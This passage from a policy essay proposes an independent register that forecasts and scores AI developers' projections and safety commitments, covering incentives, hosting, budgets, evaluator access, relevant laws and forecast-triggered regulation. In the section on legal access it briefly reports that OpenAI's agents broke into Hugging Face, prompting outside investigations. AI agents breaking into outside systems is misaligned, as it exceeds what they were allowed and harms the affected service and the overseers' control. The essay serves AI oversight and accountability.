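To measure the effect of shame on whether developers keep their commitments, organisers could forecast every new commitment, publish a random half of the forecasts and seal the rest until the deadline. If developers kept more of the commitments with published forecasts, publishing probably helped. But the experiment would need about 90 commitments in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% kept to 70% kept, and the whole industry hasn't made that many clear, dated commitments. The sealed forecasts also couldn't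 serve as early warnings.

### Would scoring silence developers?

Companies might respond to outside scrutiny by publishing less. If a developer gives something a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the miss will make headlines, while a competitor that published no forecast avoids that risk. Anthropic published a detailed roadmap, admitted that some of its testing had fallen short, and received a verdict of "partly kept", which a company with no roadmap would have avoided. If outsiders punish candour like this, the most open developers will have the most reason to stop publishing.

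Ordinary companies do sometimes stop publishing forecasts. *Is Silence Golden?* (2011), by Shuping Chen, Dawn Matsumoto and Shiva Rajgopal, studied American companies that gave up quarterly earnings guidance. It found that they had tended to perform poorly beforehand, and that their share prices fell on average when they announced the decision. So the fear that developers will stop publishing projections is realistic, but stopping can hurt a company too, at least where investors are used to getting numbers and take their disappearance as bad news.

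Developers seem unlikely to stop predicting what their models will do, because dated predictions help them raise money and hire people, and a few bad scores won't change that. They may well make the dates vaguer. Safety goals are at much greater risk, because few investors demand them and a company can drop one without losing a sale. Anthropic's roadmap lost its only dated alignment goal in October 2026 even though no shadow forecast had prompted the change, which suggests that such goals are fragile anyway.

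One response is to give developers credit for publishing projections. A yearly report could first list how many dated, checkable statements each company made, then how they turned out. Companies that published nothing would rank last on the first count. But a developer could earn credit with 50 trivial projections, so the report should count only statements that outsiders thought uncertain, say those they gave a 20% to 80% chance of being true. The credit would also do little to offset bad headlines, which the report's publishers don't control.

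Another reply is to treat unanswered questions as missing data. Suppose the register asks ten questions, and a developer answers only the three it is surest of, with an excellent average Brier score of 0.04. If the report prints only that score, the developer benefits from skipping the other seven. If it also prints "3 of 10 answered", readers can see that most of the developer's record is unknown. Its average over all ten could have been anywhere from 0.012, if the other seven answers had been perfect, to 0.712, if they had all been as wrong as possible.

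A bolder version fills in the outsiders' forecast wherever the developer gives none, so the two tie on that question. A developer that disagrees with the outsiders should then expect to score better by answering. If it believes 70% and they say 40%, it expects to beat them by (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09. This gives any company that trusts its own judgement and cares about its average score a reason to answer, but most executives probably care more about avoiding one embarrassing miss. This method also scores the developer on answers it never gave, so the report should show the result only beside the plain count.

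Governments could remove the advantage of silence by making disclosure compulsory, but that would not make companies candid. A company forced to give a number could copy the latest shadow forecast, which would guarantee that it matched the forecasters' accuracy but give the public no new information. Collecting both sides' answers under seal on the same day would prevent copying, but the company's lawyers could still choose whichever number is safest to defend. It is also easier for a law to require safety goals than to require ambitious ones, so a developer that has to publish five goals will pick five it is sure to meet.

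Delaying publication might get more honest answers from developers. The Federal Reserve's staff can write frankly partly because their forecasts stay secret for five years. An AI developer could file its probabilities with a trusted outsider, who would publish them after one year, when they would reveal less to competitors and cause less embarrassment. Scoring would work just as well. But the forecasts would be most useful during that year, and anyone who needed them would have to wait.

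## Who could run it, and with what access and legal backing

The host needs to be an organisation that will still exist in a decade and doesn't need the developer's money, because it may have to hold sealed forecasts for a year or publish an unwelcome verdict on the developer's safety goals. No organisation does all of this work yet. The table compares four kinds of host.

| Host | Independence | Access to developers | Continuity | Cost |
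|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Good if it refuses developers' money, but it may rely on one or two donors | Whatever developers agree to | Depends on grants | Low |
| University panel | Good on paper, though some members will want developers' grants or jobs | Probably less than specialist evaluators get | People leave when the project ends | Lowest, if the university already pays the professors |
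| Public office | Free of developers, but exposed to politicians | A law can grant it | Best, once the law exists | Highest, and slow to set up |
| Consortium paid by developers | Weakest | Easiest | Lasts as long as its members like the results | Trivial for the developers |

A nonprofit can set strict funding rules. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses their models for free and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But a nonprofit with such rules often relies on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. If a donor that large changed its priorities, a register could close long before it had enough results to rank anyone.

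METR would be an awkward choice to run the forecasts. The answers to many of the questions would depend on its measurements, some of its staff publish their own forecasts, and developers could withdraw its access.

The usual precedent for an industry body is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes something similar for AI. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, the institute put them through the same tests as the older cars and found that they cost more to repair. A shadow forecaster would check a developer's claims in much the same way. But the institute is a poor precedent for a body that AI developers fund, because its money comes from insurers, who lose money when cars crash, and not from carmakers.

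Frazier suggests three possible sources of money: AI insurers, if that market develops; a trust set up by the largest developers, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board; or the central bank, which funds America's consumer finance regulator. A trust could work if the developers paid the full amount at the start and couldn't withdraw it after an unfavorable verdict.

A public office like Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility would have the strongest claim to developers' data, but it would need legislation first. For now, a nonprofit with several donors seems the most practical host. It should arrange in advance for a university library to take over the register of forecasts if the nonprofit closes.

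### A minimum version

A version that used only public information could start with four full-time people: an editor, a registrar, an analyst to do the scoring and someone to run the panel. They could write 15 new questions a quarter, or 60 a year, with a third each on projections, on safety goals and commitments, and on short-term measurements such as test scores. Forty outsiders would answer them, half of them AI specialists and half generalists with good forecasting records. A quarter has 13 weeks, which could go like this:

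- Weeks 1–2: the registrar collects new statements and drafts the questions.
- Weeks 3–6: developers have 30 days to correct the drafts.
- Week 7: the editor fixes the wording.
- Weeks 8–9: forecasters answer without seeing one another's answers.
- Week 10: the host publishes both groups' medians and a selection of their reasons.
- Weeks 11–13: resolvers decide the questions that have come due, and the analyst publishes the scores.

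The weakness of this calendar is that it is slow. If a developer published a projection in week 3, the panel wouldn't forecast it until week 21, when it would have four months of information that the developer didn't have. For important projections, ten panel members should give a quick forecast within two weeks, using the draft criteria.

The amounts in this budget are assumptions for a small American organisation.

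| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 people at $180,000, including benefits | $720,000 |
| Forecasters | 40 people, 4 rounds, 4 hours each at $100 an hour | $64,000 |
| Resolvers | 60 questions, 3 people, 3 hours each at $150 an hour | $81,000 |
| Lawyers, insurance and accounts | Fixed sum | $100,000 |
| Website, archive and software | Fixed sum | $60,000 |
| Contingency | 15% | $154,000 |
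| Total | | About $1.2 million |

Salaries make up most of the cost. If the host had to pay each person $300,000 to compete with AI companies, the total would rise to about $1.7 million. That is still less than the $2.74 million that Epoch AI received in March 2026 for one public tracker of data centres, though that grant may cover more than a year.

Inside access would cost much more. METR's study at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks. Two such visits a year to each of five developers would occupy about five people full-time, adding roughly $1.6 million a year at $300,000 each. Donors are willing to pay for this kind of work. METR's *Updates* reports that the group raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, though for investigations and research that go well beyond what a register needs.

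### Three levels of access

A resolver with access only to the public record can determine whether a policy still contains a promise, when a company released a model and how the model scored on an outsider's test. A good question for this level is "Will Anthropic's roadmap contain a dated alignment goal on July 1, 2027?", because anyone can look up the answer. The resolver couldn't determine how often OpenAI's agents need help with a three-day task unless OpenAI published the figure.

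The resolver needs confidential evidence for that, and a developer can provide it under an agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic also set conditions for evaluators, such as holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

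A resolver should copy two terms from the agreement behind METR's November study of Anthropic. They let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all accepted this sort of arrangement, giving non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Participation by several developers matters for a register because they are hard to compare if only one gives outsiders access.

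Access works best when there is a definite claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims and report publicly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the science is too young for anyone to say what good evidence would look like. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence. A register could help with the first problem, because writing resolution criteria turns a loose statement into a claim that somebody can check, but it can't establish what good evidence would look like.

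The third level is a legal right to see the evidence. When a developer refuses to cooperate, only this right can settle a question such as how much computing power OpenAI gave to its superalignment work. It would also let an inspector check whether a developer had shown evaluators only its best data. However, a regulator would normally hold this right and might have to keep its findings secret.

Politicians can send a company questions without a legal right to its records, but the company doesn't have to hand those records over. On September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood Research data for only a limited period after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether it had refused them anything.

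### The OpenAI dismissals

Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accounts of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, all of whom OpenAI fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though never in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but the department hadn't finished. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting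 safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR.

According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR.

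Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If Korbak's is accurate, a developer can dismiss the person an evaluator depends on because he did something close to his job. If OpenAI's is complete, the dismissals may have had nothing to do with METR. But OpenAI's other employees can't be sure of that either, and some will probably tell evaluators less until they are.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow METR's access. OpenAI hasn't ended that access, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised on September 12. He thinks they may satisfy a weaker pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with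 independent auditors or evaluators. A register would list the two pledges as separate commitments, each with its own verdict.

Voluntary access has been useful but unreliable. An agreement would be safer if it named the employees who may speak to the evaluator, listed what they may share and protected them from discipline for sharing it. The evaluator should also have the right to announce when the developer removes a contact. A forecasting body should rely on confidential evidence for only a minority of its questions. Otherwise, one developer could stop much of its work by ending an agreement.

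### What the law already requires

American state laws mostly require developers to describe their safety practices and report incidents. Europe's code of practice comes much closer to providing what a shadow forecaster needs.

| Law or code | Relevant duties of the largest developers | Use for a register |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and any material change with reasons within 30 days; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Dated, explained changes to published policies |
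| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same kind of record, with faster incident reports to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 | Possible outside evidence about safety commitments |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published July 2025 | Estimate when a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far | A required projection, but the public has no right to see it |

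SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. They have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries would help forecasters, but they aren't public. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, including forecasts that turned out wrong. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

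SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report certain serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, so the law offers little protection to an employee who gives it information.

A company that signs the safety chapter of the European code must define tiers of systemic risk, usually in terms of what a model can do. In its safety framework, the company must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take account of surveys and combined forecasts, but the code doesn't require anyone to compare these outside forecasts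 with the company's own estimate.

Outsiders have no right to see the estimate, though a company may choose to publish it. The EU's AI Office gets the unredacted framework. The company must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out.

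The AI Office could fix much of this without a new law. It could ask an outside panel to forecast the same tiers, keep those forecasts sealed until each date had passed, and then publish its own comparison with the companies' estimates. The companies would have to agree to let their estimates be released, but after two or three years these shouldn't reveal much to competitors.

### Securities law as a second route

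A listed company also has to be careful about what it tells investors. Since 1995, American law has given "forward-looking" statements, which are statements about plans or future performance, a safe harbour from private lawsuits. The company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

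The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Congress left them out because a new company has no public record for investors to judge it by. Someone who buys shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive.

The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be mistaken. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion made it misleading. Suppose a company tells investors it expects an automated researcher by 2028, while its own planning documents put the chance at 10%. The company could lose in court because of those documents. A shadow forecast of 10% would be much weaker evidence, since it would show only that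 outsiders disagreed.

Companies can also argue that a statement was "puffery", vague optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on. In 2024 a court dismissed an investor suit over Elon Musk's timelines for self-driving Teslas, and Caruso notes that his statements were characterised in the case as "corporate puffery". The defence is generally weaker for precise claims, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the date and the probability that a register needs.

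Anthropic stated on November 10, 2026 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The safe harbour didn't apply to that statement because the company was registering shares for an initial public offering. The statement rested partly on models Anthropic expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from its current ones.

An internal forecast had therefore triggered a safety policy, and Anthropic had disclosed that forecast to investors in a document that carries legal risk. But outsiders don't know how likely Anthropic thought the acceleration was, when it expected it, or which future models it had in mind. A registrar could ask for all three. Even without an answer, the register should record the statement as a projection, with a follow-up question on whether METR or another outside evaluator finds a doubling of the pace by the end of 2027.

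Securities law protects investors rather than the public. If a company plays down a danger and its share price doesn't fall, investors have nothing to sue over. Cases also take years. A register will probably benefit more from using the filings as a source of carefully checked statements than from lawsuits over bad forecasts.

### Proposals to require more

OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. The company's September post shows how such tracking could help forecasters predict the effect of a pause. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model on August 7, the computing power it used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Computing power for its other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Total use hardly changed, so the restriction mainly moved training to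 other models.

However, the proposal leaves out the parts that would make it a check. OpenAI doesn't say who would choose or audit the measures, and it wants to balance openness against protecting proprietary information. It also asks only for tracking of past results. A law designed to help forecasters would specify a short list of figures, including success and intervention rates for tasks that take several days, and require each company to give a range for the same figures a year ahead.

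In March 2025, METR recommended that the American government measure how far leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. It also suggested preparing rules, in case they became necessary, that would require companies to report large training runs and submit their safety plans to external oversight. A government measurement would give shadow forecasters something close to an official statistic, which they have lacked from the start. But the right measure isn't obvious, and METR's study of Anthropic produced a wide range even with deep access.

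Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a proposal for companies to publish more detailed projections of risk for the coming months and years, and what they are doing about those risks. Outsiders could then judge whether the preparations were adequate, and auditors could check whether the company had carried them out. Of these ideas, this one would help a register most, because it would make the projections themselves public.

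### When a forecast has legal consequences

Abaluck would go much further and let forecasts trigger regulation. A public agency or its contractor would run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, assuming the developer continued as planned. If the estimate passed a threshold, the developer would have to pause until the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Developers that hid information would face heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and possibly criminal charges.

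The forecast risk of a dangerous ability can rise before the ability shows up in a test, whereas rules that wait for the test may come too late. To address some obvious objections, Abaluck would run the forecasting models in sealed environments, so one developer couldn't use its model to read another's code. Developers also wouldn't know which models were used to evaluate them. The models would first have to perform well against human forecasters, and Abaluck accepts that the best humans still forecast better when both have similar information.

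Random error is a bigger difficulty than it first appears. Take Abaluck's example of a level that clearly calls for action, a 10% risk of extinction within a year. Suppose the real risk is a steady 6% and the monthly estimates are typically off by 3 percentage points. Any one estimate then has about a 9% chance of crossing the line by accident. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.91¹², or about 68%. Requiring two high estimates in a row cuts this to about 8%, if the errors in different months are independent. They probably wouldn't be, since the same model would make the same mistake twice. (A 6% risk of extinction would be a good reason to pause anyway, which shows how hard it is to choose the threshold.)

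A trigger also removes evidence about its own accuracy. If a high estimate makes the developer pause, nobody can score the forecast, because it assumed that development would continue. If the estimate is low, development continues and a disaster could show that it was too low, but the record would never show that an estimate was too high. Abaluck proposes testing the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, test results and small security incidents. That is sensible, but a model that predicts release dates very well could still be very poor at predicting pandemics.

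A developer facing a pause would also have strong reasons to lobby the forecasters, hire them away or challenge them in court. Under Abaluck's plan, the public sees only the models' probabilities, and regulators keep the explanations under seal. A company that lost months of work because of a forecast would ask a judge to unseal the explanation. Forecasters on a human panel might hesitate to say 11% if a forecast of 10% would stop a company's work. The host would need a formal appeals process, insurance against lawsuits and much stricter conflict-of-interest rules, and a $1.2 million budget wouldn't cover that.

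A milder consequence would avoid most of these problems. If the panel's forecast passed a published threshold, the developer would have to respond in writing within 30 days, and the regulator could send in an auditor. A false alarm would take up a few weeks of staff time. Development would continue in the meantime, so the forecast could still be scored.
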